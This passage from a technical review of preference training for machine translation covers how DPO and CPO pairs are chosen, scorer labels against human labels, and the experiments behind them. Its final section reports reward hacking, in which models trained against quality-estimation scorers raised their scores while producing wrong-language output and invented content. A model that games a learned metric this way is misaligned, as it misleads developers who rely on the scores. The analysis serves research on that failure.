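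| Training | From English: chrF | COMET | Into English: chrF | COMET | Agreement with linguists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.25 | 84.32 | 58.87 | 82.77 | 53.25% |
| SFT on chosen translations | 53.29 | 84.26 | 59.30 | 82.79 | 58.50% |
| DPO | 49.90 | 84.64 | 58.34 | 83.05 | 59.50% |
| DPO with imitation term | 52.42 | 84.99 | 59.43 | 83.16 | 58.25% |
| CPO | 52.95 | 85.05 | 59.62 | 83.14 | 59.50% |

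CPO raised COMET in both directions, while SFT on the same chosen translations barely changed it, which suggests that the rejected translations helped. CPO also raised chrF, so here both the learned metric and the character-based one show an improvement. When translating from English, a larger model, TowerInstruct-13B, gained 0.42 COMET points with CPO and lost 0.21 with SFT.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The SFT run used one pass over the data, while the preference-loss runs used three, and its learning rate was twenty times as high as theirs. Better tuning of SFT might have closed some of the gap. DPO without the imitation term raised COMET less and lowered chrF. During that run, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected translations fell, as theory predicts when the two are similar.

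The rise in agreement with the linguists is modest. Assuming all 400 rated sources were counted, the CPO model ranked the pair correctly for 238 of them, up from 213 before training. The SFT model, which was trained without rejected translations, got 234 right. TowerInstruct-13B also got 238 without any preference training, while ALMA-13B-R got half right, as guessing would. These results are only indirect evidence of how well the models translate, because they measure how well the models rank existing translations, and nobody rated the models' own.

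More data might have further improved translation from English. Agrawal and colleagues trained on between 200 and 1,000 sources per direction. COMET scores stopped improving after about 400 sources for translation into English, but were still rising at 1,000 for translation from English. The researchers suggest that the model had more to learn about writing other languages because it had seen less text in them during its original training.

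### Gains in languages outside the training data

In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024) trained a much smaller model on pairs of its own translations. The model has 500 million parameters and translates from English into 30 languages. It is a conventional translation model rather than a general language model, with one network that encodes the source and another that generates the translation.

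Uhlig and colleagues ran five rounds of a procedure they call Direct Quality Optimization (DQO). In each round, they took 8,000 English segments and assigned each one a target language of Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian or Spanish. The model produced 64 sampled translations and one greedy translation per segment, and CometKiwi scored them. They used the top-scoring translation as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those that scored at least slightly lower. They then trained the model with eight passes of DPO over these pairs. The improved model produced the candidates for the next round, so the pairs always came from a recent version of the model.

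They then tested all 30 languages on FLORES+, an updated version of FLORES-200. The table multiplies COMET by 100 to match the earlier ones.

| Target languages | COMET before | COMET after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in the preference data | 84.2 | 85.6 | 34.5 | 35.3 |
| 25 not in the preference data | 88.1 | 89.4 | 34.1 | 35.3 |
| 11 of those 25, unrelated to the training languages | 87.9 | 89.3 | 31.2 | 32.5 |

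Languages absent from the preference data gained about as much as those in it. BLEU rose for every language except Hindi, which was one of the five training languages. This is very different from CPO's result, perhaps because the chosen translations here came from the model itself and so couldn't introduce another system's style.

Some of the improvement could come from behaviour that helps in any language, such as not leaving words out. But Uhlig and colleagues also found changes specific to one language. Latvian respells foreign names, so George Clooney becomes Džordžs Klūnijs. The original model did this inconsistently, while the trained model did it almost always. It could hardly have learned the rule from German or Hindi. Uhlig and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned both spellings from its original training data, which varied in quality, and that preference training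 made everything associated with good translations more likely.

If this explanation is right, a scorer's bias could spread in the same way. A preference for shorter sentences, learned from five languages, might also appear in the other 25, where developers would be less likely to look for it.

To check the gains, professional translators marked errors in 100 translated segments each for Lithuanian and Japanese, neither closely related to the training languages. The average MQM-weighted error score fell significantly in both, from 6.40 to 5.03 for Lithuanian and from 6.26 to 5.22 for Japanese (both statistically significant). This is probably the strongest human evidence in favour of scorer-labelled pairs, because the translators identified specific errors and the preference training included neither language.

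The samples were still small. In Lithuanian, the number of segments too bad to count as translations fell from three to one. At 25 points per segment, that drop accounts for more than a third of the improvement. But major errors also fell, from 0.95 to 0.80 per segment in Lithuanian and from 1.15 to 0.93 in Japanese.

The model may have had an unusual amount to gain. Conventional translation models learn from huge collections of web text that software has sorted into sentence pairs. Uhlig and colleagues cite an audit in which 15% of the pairs in one such collection and 32% in another did not match in meaning. When they repeated DQO with a larger English-to-German model whose training data they had, its perplexity on that data rose from 7.2 to 9.4 while its COMET scores improved. The model had moved away from the text it was trained to imitate, which makes sense if much of that text was bad.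 A model fine-tuned on careful translations has learned fewer errors that DQO could correct.

### A smaller language

Slovene has much less training text than German or Chinese. Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025, *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*) wanted an open model reliable enough to translate large amounts of English text into Slovene. They started from GaMS-9B-Instruct, a version of Gemma 2 adapted to Slovene, which often answered in the wrong language or stopped halfway through an article.

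They translated about 107,000 Wikipedia and news articles with GaMS and with EuroLLM-9B-Instruct, another open model, and kept about 35,000 pairs. The scorer labelled only 55% of these. For the other 45%, simple rules identified the worse translation:

| How the pair was made | Share of data |
|---|---|
| CometKiwi scores differ by more than 0.05 | 55% |
| One translation is in the wrong language | 22% |
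| The rejected text is the chosen one with an unwanted label, such as "Slovene translation:", added at the start | 20% |
| One translation is less than half as long as the source | 3% |

After DPO training, the share of Wikipedia articles with a translation in the wrong language fell from 9.5% to 0.6%, and the share with a translation that was cut short fell from 3.5% to 0.2%. EuroLLM's combined rate for the two errors was 1.4%, so the trained model made these errors less often than either of the models that produced its data.

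Among articles without such failures, the average COMET score on Wikipedia rose from 0.722 to 0.757. These articles had no reference translations, so Vajda and colleagues probably used the same scorer that had labelled the pairs. On SloBench, a public benchmark with hidden references, BLEU rose only from 32.1 to 32.5, still slightly below EuroLLM's 32.7. SloBench tests single sentences, on which GaMS rarely made the gross errors even before this training.

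The large improvement is therefore in the problems that rules can detect. Anyone can check it without trusting a learned scorer, by counting answers in the wrong language. Vajda and colleagues didn't train on the rule-based pairs alone, so it's hard to tell what the scorer's pairs added, and no human evaluators rated the results. The method needs little compute. Making the data took 12 GPU hours and the final training run took 112.

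### Language models as judges

Two studies from 2026 used general-purpose language models in place of some of the older scorers. *From Utterance to Vividity* (2026) deals with subtitles, which need to be vivid as well as accurate. People and language models scored ten translations of each of 500 subtitle lines for vividness. The human and model rankings agreed closely enough that the researchers used language models both to guide training and to evaluate the results.

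Checking the judge first is good practice, but the check covers only translations produced before training. A model trained against the judge may learn to produce lines that the judge scores highly for vividness but viewers find overdone. An evaluation with a similar judge would probably not detect this, so people would need to score the trained model's subtitles too.

*CLewR* trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with different preference losses and used GPT-5.1 to score its translations. For translation from English, the average score was 84.3 out of 100 with DPO, 85.4 with CPO and 88.8 with X-ALMA's adaptive rejection loss. The study's own method, which orders training examples by difficulty and periodically restarts the sequence, raised CPO's score to 88.0 but slightly lowered the other two. These scores compare the methods with one another, not with the untrained model. Because the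 scores vary this much with the loss, a failed DPO run is weak evidence that the pairs are useless.

### Pairs labelled by people

Human labels would make a useful standard for judging scorer labels. In *A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models*, Zhu, Trenous and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called MAPLE from WMT texts, covering translation from German and Chinese into English and the reverse. For each of 4,400 training sources, two professional translators scored five translations side by side from 1 to 6. One was the human reference, and the other four came from VicunaMT, the 7-billion-parameter model they wanted to improve. At the pace of Agrawal and colleagues' linguists, this scoring would have taken about 460 hours.

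Their loss uses the size of each preference as well as its direction. For two translations, it sets the probability of the human ranking at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(d\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)]\big)$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two human scores. This is the preference term from CPO with $d$ in place of the constant $\beta$. If the model currently considers the two translations equally probable, a difference of 2 points pushes them apart ten times as strongly as a difference of 0.2. For five translations, Zhu and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on.

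| Training of VicunaMT | Average COMET, WMT 2022 |
|---|---|
| None | 81.25 |
| SFT on the references | 82.07 |
| SFT on the translations people rated best | 82.06 |
| Ranking with score differences | 83.00 |
| Ranking without score differences | 82.22 |

Learning from the full ranking worked better than imitating the best translations, but most of the extra gain disappeared when Zhu and colleagues set all the score differences to 1. This matters for scorer-labelled data because DPO and CPO use only the order of the translations. A developer could put the scorer's differences into the same formula, but those differences would be less reliable than ones based on the average of two professionals' scores. SFT on up to 1.4 million ordinary sentence pairs never matched the result from MAPLE's 4,400 sources.

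Human raters confirmed the gains. On the same scale as before, they rated the trained model 3.7% to 5.7% higher than VicunaMT, depending on the translation direction, and 2.5% to 5.0% higher than the model fine-tuned on references. The margin of error was 1.7 percentage points.

For Chinese to English, the improvement over VicunaMT was 5.7%. In the same direction, ALMA-13B-R's score rose 6.2%, from 4.86 to 5.16, with pairs labelled almost entirely by scorers. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the starting models, raters and scales were different, and ALMA could also learn from GPT-4's translations. Still, it suggests that scorer labels can produce gains of a similar size.

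Translators also create preference pairs whenever they correct machine output. The corrected text, or post-edit, is the chosen translation and the original is the rejected one. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) argue that such pairs are reliable because the editor made each change to improve the text. They cite earlier work in which people agreed less when choosing between two translations than when rating them on a five-point scale.

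Berger and colleagues used 7,000 post-edits for English to German and 9,290 for English to Russian, although editors had left more than half of the Russian translations unchanged. They trained the language model TowerBase by SFT on the post-edits, by preference training, or by SFT followed by preference training. The combination worked best. For German, SFT alone reached 97.0 on the largest version of xCOMET, and adding preference training with an imitation term raised this to 97.6. For Russian, the score rose from 93.6 to 94.8. SFT alone had made both the original German translations and their corrected versions more probable, because the two texts are so similar. Preference training widened the gap between their probabilities.

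Preference training without imitation scored only 72.9 in Russian. TowerBase often translated its instructions instead of the source text into Russian, and this training did little to correct that.

The best models in both languages scored higher on xCOMET than the professional post-edits they had learned from, which scored 97.0 and 93.8. The models' translations may be better, but no human evaluators checked. A smaller version of xCOMET also determined when each training run stopped, so even an experiment with human preferences relied on a learned scorer. *StalePO* (2026) proposes a token-level preference loss for old post-edits.

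Adding human comparisons to the scorer-labelled data barely changed Xu and colleagues' results. The average xCOMET score rose from 93.95 to 94.05 for translation from English and fell from 89.26 to 89.11 for translation into English. In the 2,000 human comparisons, people chose between Google Translate's and GPT-4's translations of about 1,000 English sentences into German and about 1,000 into Chinese. Xu and colleagues left out ties, which made up 19% of the German pairs and 27% of the Chinese pairs. They suspect that the ties and human bias limited the effect, and mention cases in which they preferred GPT-4's translation but the annotators chose Google's.

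There is little reason to expect a larger effect in this test, because the human pairs made up only about 7% of the training data and the evaluation used the same scorers that had labelled the rest. Human labels are most valuable where people disagree with the scorers, but learning from those cases could lower the model's scores even as its translations improved.

A fair comparison would have people and a scorer label the same candidates, train one model on each set of labels, and ask new evaluators to compare the models' translations. MAPLE, released by Zhu and colleagues, already includes human labels for its 22,000 training translations, so most of the expensive work is done. A QE scorer could label the same translations at little cost.

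## Training experiments: which candidates and which pairs work

A developer who has chosen DPO or CPO must still decide where the candidates come from and how far apart the two translations in a pair should be. Several teams have kept the training method fixed and changed only the pairs. Nearly all of them evaluated their models with automatic metrics, often the same ones used to label the data, so the results are stronger evidence of how to raise metric scores than of how to improve translations.

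### Pooled candidates and the model's own

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues repeated the original CPO experiment with the same starting model (ALMA-13B), source sentences and settings, but varied the candidate translations. The standard pool has three translations of each source sentence: the human reference, GPT-4's and ALMA's. For the pairs made only from ALMA's output, they sampled 50 translations per source sentence and picked pairs so that the average scores matched those of the pooled data, 97.3 for the chosen translations and 87.8 for the rejected ones. They used xCOMET to label all the pairs in this table, which gives results for translation from English on WMT 2022.

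| Pairs used for CPO | xCOMET | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA-13B) | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| Standard pool | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| Pool without the reference | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| Pool without GPT-4 | 92.22 | 83.16 | 46.82 |
| Pool without ALMA | 92.74 | 83.13 | 48.54 |
| Reference always chosen | 86.97 | 80.01 | 39.81 |
| GPT-4 always chosen | 90.50 | 78.81 | 50.22 |
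| Own outputs, matched to the pool | 92.69 | 82.91 | 49.02 |
| Own outputs, best setting | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 |

Training on preference pairs from the standard pool raised both learned scores but cut chrF from 49.5 to 47.7. SFT on the same chosen translations raised chrF to 50.3, so the drop comes from training against the rejected ones. For translation into English, CPO raised all three metrics.

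Removing the references from the pool brought chrF back to 50.7, higher than before training, but cut the gain on CometKiwi from 2.4 points to 0.8. MetricX, which wasn't used in the labelling, showed the same pattern. Its error score fell from 1.83 to 1.64 with the full pool, but only to 1.78 without the references. The model may have learned something useful from the references, with chrF falling because of harmless changes in wording. Or the references may have pushed the model towards wording that learned scorers overrate. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did no human evaluation, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

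Pairs made from the model's own outputs largely avoid the trade-off between CometKiwi and chrF. They came within 0.7 points of pairs from the pool on CometKiwi and lost only half a point of chrF. They also need no GPT-4 translations or references, which matters for languages where neither is good.

Labelling the pairs with chrF instead of xCOMET gave the opposite results. The reference matches itself perfectly, so it was always the preferred translation, and CPO lowered even chrF, to 42.5. Without the references, chrF-labelled pairs raised chrF to 51.1 and lowered CometKiwi to 79.4.

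### Why choosing the reference can damage the model

Training on the dataset where the reference was always the chosen translation made the model worse on all three metrics, in both directions. In translation from English, Czech and Icelandic lost 12 to 13 points on xCOMET, while German and Russian gained slightly, although their chrF scores fell by 8 to 10 points. The average MetricX score improved slightly, from 1.83 to 1.79.

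Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues kept a pair only if the reference scored higher than the rejected translation on xCOMET, so bad labels are not an obvious cause, at least by the scorer's standard. The references themselves weren't harmful, since SFT on them raised all three metrics for translation from English. The problem appears only when the loss contrasts the references with machine translations.

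A likely explanation is that the model learns from these pairs to distinguish human translations from machine ones. If the chosen text is always human and the rejected text always a machine's, anything that separates the two predicts the label, whether or not it relates to quality. People restructure sentences, drop words and choose rarer phrases more often than translation models do. The model can reduce the loss by making typical machine wording less probable, and that wording includes most of the good translations it can produce. CPO makes this worse because it has no frozen copy of the model to limit the drift. It also updates the model most strongly on pairs where the model gives the rejected translation a higher probability, which is probably the case for most human-machine pairs.

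The GPT-4 row fits this explanation. GPT-4 was the best of the three systems by xCOMET, but always choosing its translations lowered both learned scores for translation from English. xCOMET fell by 1.4 points, compared with 4.9 when the reference was always chosen, and CometKiwi fell by 2.4, compared with 1.2. SFT on GPT-4's translations did not lower xCOMET and lowered CometKiwi by only 0.3 points.

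In the standard pool, the reference can be either the chosen or the rejected translation, so the contrast between human and machine is less consistent, but it doesn't cancel out. The rejected translations averaged 78.5 on chrF and the chosen ones 76.0, because xCOMET often ranked the reference last. On balance, the pairs pushed the model away from the references' wording. That could explain why chrF fell after training on the standard pool, but not why it fell much further when the reference was always chosen. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that samples from one model have similar properties, which leaves less room for such swings. In the matched own-output pairs, the chosen translations averaged 57.2 on chrF and the rejected ones 55.7, so the chosen translations at least scored higher on both metrics.

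### The quality of each half

With 50 samples per source, a developer can adjust the quality of the chosen and rejected translations separately. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained one model on each of the nine datasets described earlier, which combine three levels of chosen quality with three levels of rejected quality. The models' average xCOMET scores over all ten translation directions ranged from 90.4 to 91.3, compared with about 89.9 for ALMA-13B before training. Every combination therefore raised the score, by half a point to nearly one and a half points depending on the pairs.

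In the best dataset, the chosen translations scored 98.2 on average and the rejected ones 84.5. ALMA's greedy translations of the same sources averaged 93.1, so the chosen translations scored about 5% above the model's normal output and the rejected ones about 10% below it. Lowering the rejected average to 75.4 while keeping the chosen average at 98.2 reduced the result to 90.9. Results were also worse when the chosen translations scored low or the rejected ones scored almost as high as the greedy output.

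These percentages are ratios of xCOMET scores and would differ for another scorer or a weaker model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also picked the best of the nine using the same WMT 2022 test set on which they reported its results, which slightly inflates its score. On WMT 2023, the winner still beat the matched own-output dataset for translation from English, by 0.6 points on xCOMET and 0.9 on CometKiwi. For translation into English, the xCOMET difference was only 0.03.

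### Artificially bad translations

Developers could make rejected translations with far less effort by damaging good ones. The CPO team tried this with ALMA-13B. They kept the chosen translations and replaced each rejected one with a damaged copy of the chosen text, deleting words with probability 0.15 and swapping neighbouring words with probability 0.3.

| Rejected translation | From English: CometKiwi | xCOMET | Into English: CometKiwi | xCOMET |
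|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA-13B) | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| None (SFT on the chosen) | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| Damaged copy | 83.13 | 92.80 | 82.18 | 88.23 |
| Lowest-scoring real candidate | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

With damaged copies as the rejected translations, most of CPO's advantage over SFT disappeared. This is expected from the loss function, because a competent model already assigns scrambled text a very low probability. If the damaged copy's log-probability is 40 below the chosen translation's, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the preference term pushes them apart only about 4% as strongly as when the two are equally probable. The model therefore learns almost nothing from the pair, even though it is correctly labelled and has a large gap in quality.

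A real candidate is different because the model, or one like it, might produce it. In the same experiment, dropping ALMA's own translations from the pool notably reduced performance when translating from English. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found a smaller effect of half a point on CometKiwi and no effect on xCOMET.

### Which ranks to pair

Yang and colleagues compared pairing rules with BLOOMZ-mt, a 7.1-billion-parameter multilingual language model. They ranked its sampled translations by MBR score, using the metric BLEURT, and trained it with DPO on the Chinese sources of the WMT 2020 test set. The table gives BLEURT scores on the WMT 2021 Chinese-to-English test set, where the model scored 60.3 before DPO.

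| Pairing rule | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 63.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Best, middle, worst | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Consecutive | 62.5 | 62.4 | 60.4 |
| Stride of 2, 4 or 8 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

One pair per source did about as well as several. Only the consecutive rule with 32 candidates clearly failed. It used 31 pairs per source and lost nearly all the improvement. Smaller differences may not mean much, because Yang and colleagues report 62.3 in this comparison and 63.3 in another for what seems to be the same setup, with eight candidates and a stride of 2.

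The consecutive rule has a problem beyond the noise in its labels. At the start of DPO training every pair gets the same weight, so the pushes on the middle candidates cancel: the second candidate is rejected in the first pair and chosen in the next, and so on down the list. Writing $h_i$ for the gradient of the $i$-th candidate's log-probability, the sum over the pairs is

$$(h_1 - h_2) + (h_2 - h_3) + \dots + (h_{n-1} - h_n) = h_1 - h_n$$

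At first, training on the 31 pairs therefore has the same effect as training on the single pair of best and worst. Later, a margin of 1 between every two neighbours requires a margin of 31 between the first candidate and the last, which could take the model a long way from its starting point. Using fewer candidates or a stride reduces this total margin. *M2PO* (2025) also uses several pairs per source, but with CPO and an added constraint on the ranking as a whole.

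With a suitable rule for choosing pairs, Yang and colleagues achieved their aim of training a model to match the quality of MBR selection without its extra computation. Using the rule that adds the middle candidate, the trained BLOOMZ-mt scored 63.9 on BLEURT and 78.7 on COMET with ordinary beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial translations at each step. Before training, the model scored 63.4 and 78.3 when the best of 32 samples was picked by MBR score, which took hundreds of comparisons.

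DPO worked less well where MBR selection helped little. A version of the model already fine-tuned on French and English gained almost nothing on COMET from MBR selection, and DPO on the resulting pairs lowered its French-to-English score from 86.6 to 83.4.

The strength of training mattered more than most of the pairing rules. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model reached 64.5 on BLEURT, but COMET fell from 77.0 to 71.3 and BLEU from 16.4 to 9.9, and Yang and colleagues noticed that the model had started to repeat itself. With $\beta = 0.7$, BLEURT was 63.3, COMET rose to 77.7 and BLEU was unchanged. Anyone comparing the settings by BLEURT alone would have preferred the repetitive model. Yang and colleagues did no human evaluation and relied on earlier findings that people prefer translations picked by MBR with BLEURT.

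### Using the model's own probabilities

A rule based on scores alone ignores what the model already knows. Cui and colleagues therefore look for pairs in which the worse translation is also the more probable one. Their method, confidence-reward driven preference optimization (CRPO), has two versions. One multiplies the score gap by the difference in log-probability, as described earlier. The other adds them:

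$$50\,\big[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big] + \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

Scores range from 0 to 1, and the factor of 50 puts the two terms on a similar scale. The sum and the product can lead to different choices of rejected translation. Suppose one candidate scores 0.3 below the chosen translation and has a log-probability 1 higher, while another scores 0.1 below and has a log-probability 8 higher. The first candidate has the larger sum (16 against 13), but the second has the larger product (0.8 against 0.3).

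Cui and colleagues derive the sum from how much a pair's DPO loss should change during training, assuming the trained model gives each translation a probability that grows exponentially with its score. The product comes from the CPO loss before training, weighted by the score gap. Both derivations assume the scorer is right, except that small score gaps may be noise.

ALMA-7B was trained with DPO plus an imitation term, using 64 sampled translations for each of 24,314 sources. The table gives scores averaged over ten translation directions and multiplied by 100. Of its two metrics, only BLEURT was used to label pairs, and only for the MBR ranking.

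| How the pairs were selected | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 85.59 | – |
| Score gap above a high threshold | 85.53 | 74.04 |
| CPO's pooled candidates, best against worst | 85.81 | 74.44 |
| MBR score, best against worst | 85.89 | 74.63 |
| Largest probability difference in favour of the worse translation | 85.92 | – |
| Average of two QE scores, best against worst | 85.94 | – |
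| Rejection sampling | 85.98 | 74.51 |
| CRPO, sum | 86.18 | 74.97 |
| CRPO, product | 86.12 | 74.90 |

Rejection sampling, a method from work on general language models, keeps eight candidates at random, favouring those with high scores. Both versions of CRPO beat it and every other rule. The version that uses a sum raises COMET by 0.59 points, compared with 0.35 for pairing the best and worst candidates by score. Cui and colleagues also tried pairing the model's most and least probable candidates, using the scorer to pick the preferred one. That lowered COMET to 85.08, well below the untrained model's score.

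The pairs with large score gaps gave no improvement. Cui and colleagues found that the chosen translation in these pairs was usually already the more probable one. But the high threshold also left many English-to-German sources with no pairs, which could also explain the result.

CRPO's advantage is much smaller with NLLB-1.3B, a conventional translation model. COMET rose from 83.62 to 84.69 with CRPO's sum, 84.66 with rejection sampling and 84.65 with the pooled candidates. Comparisons with the pooled candidates also don't isolate the selection rule, because the pool has three translations per source instead of 64. When Cui and colleagues added the pooled translations to ALMA-7B's own samples and used CRPO to select from both, COMET rose slightly, to 86.22 with the sum and 86.26 with the product. Outside candidates may therefore be useful if selection is limited to pairs the model can learn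 from.

A rule that selects pairs on which the model and the scorer disagree will also select pairs the scorer got wrong, like the one with the wrong time in the ferry example. The BLEURT results are somewhat reassuring because BLEURT belongs to a different family from the scorers that labelled the pairs. However, it could miss the same errors they do, and no human rated the translations.

### The order of the pairs

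Most developers shuffle their pairs. *CLewR* describes a curriculum that orders them from easy to hard. It averages three metrics to measure how similar the two translations in each pair are, and treats the least similar pairs as the easiest. Training goes through the data three times, starting with the easy pairs each time so that the model doesn't forget them. An earlier curriculum method for DPO moves through the levels of difficulty without going back.

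The experiments covered six Romance languages, using general-purpose language models and the preference data made for X-ALMA. With CPO, the curriculum raised Gemma 2's BLEU score from 33.5 to 36.2 when translating from English and from 36.4 to 40.3 when translating into English. Its COMET score rose by 0.4 and 0.7 points, respectively. Of the 20 configurations tested, 13 improved significantly, four did not change significantly and three got worse. The curriculum did not improve results with a variant of DPO.

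These models had no special training in translation, so they were partly learning the task itself, and easy examples may help most at that stage. Results were mixed for GemmaX2, which was already adapted to translation. With CPO, on translation from English, its BLEU rose from 36.4 to 37.7 but its COMET fell from 89.04 to 88.87. GemmaX2 made only one pass over the data, so the sequence never restarted and the experiment tests the order alone.

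*CLewR* also changes X-ALMA's adaptive rejection loss, which penalizes a rejected translation less when it resembles the chosen one. The original loss measures resemblance using the model's probabilities. One of the new versions instead uses the COMET similarity $c$ between the two texts (from 0 to 1) and weights the rejected translation by $e^{0.5(1-c)} - 1$. Gemma 2's COMET score rose from 88.1 to 88.4 for translation from English.

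A better measure of similarity might explain this, but so might the new weights, which are very small. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.05, and one with a similarity of 0.6 gets only 0.22. In a test on English to Romanian, keeping the original measure and reducing its constant from 1.5 to 0.1 gave a COMET score of 90.63, about the same as the new version's 90.59. Both are only slightly higher than the original's 90.54. For these data, penalizing the rejected translations less seems to do no harm, perhaps because both translations in each pair come from other systems and Gemma 2 might rarely produce the rejected one anyway.

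### Pairs made with and without context

A sentence such as "She left it there" may be impossible to translate well without the text before it, but extra text can also distract a model. Li and colleagues compared English-to-German translations that Qwen3-8B made with and without the surrounding document, and the average COMET scores were almost identical, 86.13 and 86.12. Picking the higher-scoring translation of each sentence would have raised the average to 87.17, so each condition was better on many sentences.

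Their cross-preference learning turns those differences into training pairs. Besides ordinary CPO pairs within each condition, it compares translations across conditions. If $x_w$ is the input that produced the best of the four candidates and $x_l$ is the other input, the loss for a cross-condition pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_w) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_l)]\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_w)$$

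If the context helped, the loss makes the good translation more probable when the model has the context and the worse one less probable when it doesn't. The loss doesn't directly train the model what to write without the context, which is one reason to keep the ordinary pairs as well.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | COMET without context | COMET with context |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on both kinds of input | 87.15 | 87.19 |
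| CPO on one kind of input | 87.51 | 87.58 |
| Ordinary pairs from both kinds | 87.78 | 87.85 |
| Cross-condition pairs only | 87.75 | 87.72 |
| Both kinds of pair | 87.99 | 88.06 |

Each figure averages six languages, and the SFT model had the same extra data as the others. Adding cross-condition pairs to ordinary pairs raises the score by about 0.2 points. The gain is small, but Li and colleagues also found it with two other models.

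To check whether the model used the context, Li and colleagues had GPT-5 pick out test sentences that needed it. On 2,183 such sentences from talks, document-level COMET was 78.06 without context, 78.70 with the real context and 78.02 with sentences from other documents as context. So the model made some use of relevant text, and irrelevant text barely lowered the score.

The choice of scorer made a bigger difference than the cross-condition pairs did. Ranking the candidates by BLEU instead of COMET reduced the COMET score without context from 87.99 to 86.96, slightly below SFT, but using COMET for evaluation puts BLEU at a disadvantage. As a separate check, GPT-5 rated 1,200 test sentences. Its average rating without context was 85.7 out of 100 for a jointly fine-tuned model and 87.7 for cross-preference learning. Li and colleagues report that a human evaluation of 200 cases supported GPT-5's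 ratings.

### How far apart the two translations should be

The experiments show that the two translations in a pair can be too close in score. Yang and colleagues' consecutive pairs did worst, and in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' grid, results were weaker when the rejected translation scored almost as well as the model's normal output. Vajda and colleagues required a difference of 0.05 on CometKiwi for their Slovene pairs to avoid mistaking noise in the metric for a preference.

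Results differ on whether the two translations in a pair can be too far apart in quality. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got their best result with moderately bad rejected translations. Yang and colleagues saw no harm from pairing the best candidate with the worst, even with 32 to choose from. When Li and colleagues trained with two rejected translations, removing the weaker one hurt results slightly more than removing the stronger one. *NaturalFlow* also favours large margins, for speech translation. Cui and colleagues, however, saw no gain from setting a high minimum score gap. Their minimum was at least ten times Vajda and colleagues', so it probably removed much more than near ties and left mostly pairs of a good translation and an outright failure.

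The model's own probabilities may explain some of the conflict. A scrambled sentence is useless as a rejected translation because the model would never write it, whereas the worst of 32 samples is something the model did write. Two pairs with the same score gap can have very different probabilities under the model, and of these studies only Cui and colleagues' used those probabilities to select pairs. Their best rule combined the probabilities with the score gap and beat using either one alone.

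The evaluation method probably also makes narrow gaps look better than they are. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' grid, xCOMET both labelled the pairs and scored the trained models, so pairs that xCOMET mislabelled never counted as mistakes. Human judges would notice the effects of those errors, which are more common when the scores are close. The best gap for human readers could therefore be wider than the gap that produces the highest xCOMET score.

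## Experiments in which the score rose and quality did not

In theory, a model trained hard enough against an imperfect scorer will eventually score higher without translating better, and several teams have observed this. Most of them used methods that optimize the score more aggressively than training on a fixed set of preference pairs does, so their experiments are better evidence of what scorers miss than of how often preference training goes wrong.

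### Quality estimation as a reward

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, an early account, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models, LLaMA-2-7B and NLLB-1.3B, in rounds. In each round, the model produced eight candidates for each of 1,024 sources, a QE scorer picked the best one, and the model trained on the winners. The updated model then produced the candidates for the next round. This amounts to QE fine-tuning repeated 10 or 20 times, with no rejected translations in the training data.

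Both models were tested on high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, and on low-resource ones. With COMET-QE-DA as the scorer, the reward kept rising, but BLEURT scores fell in three of the four cases, either from the start or after an initial rise.

Some outputs with obvious errors scored higher than a correct translation. For one Chinese heading, a correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84. An output that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60, and a translation into German instead of English scored 4.58.

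The scorer was trained on ratings of real translations, and probably few of those were in the wrong language or went on to add a list of advice. Like xCOMET and MetricX, it is also built on a multilingual model, so it can rate a German sentence as a good match for a Chinese one. The invented rules may have scored well because they are fluent and on topic.

These errors were rare at first and surged late in training, possibly because each round of selection starts from the results of the last. Suppose one sample in a thousand contains an error that always gets the top score. With eight candidates per source, the top-ranked translation will contain the error for about 0.8% of sources. If after each round the model made the error as often as it appeared in the top-ranked translations, that share would rise to 6% in the second round, 40% in the third and 98% in the fourth. Real models learn more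 slowly than this, but the effect can still build up over repeated rounds, whereas a fixed set of pairs goes through selection only once.

The worst case was NLLB-1.3B on the low-resource task, translation between Ukrainian and English and between Ukrainian and Czech.

| Training of NLLB-1.3B | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.2 | 59.4 | 39.5 |
| SFT, then QE selection | 73.6 | 41.4 | 20.7 |
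| SFT, then QE selection with checks | 79.3 | 65.9 | 49.8 |

Without checks, COMET rose by 2.4 points while BLEURT and chrF fell by 18 and 19. He and colleagues read the outputs and found that many were in the wrong language. They suspect that COMET and the QE scorer, which are closely related, have the same weakness.

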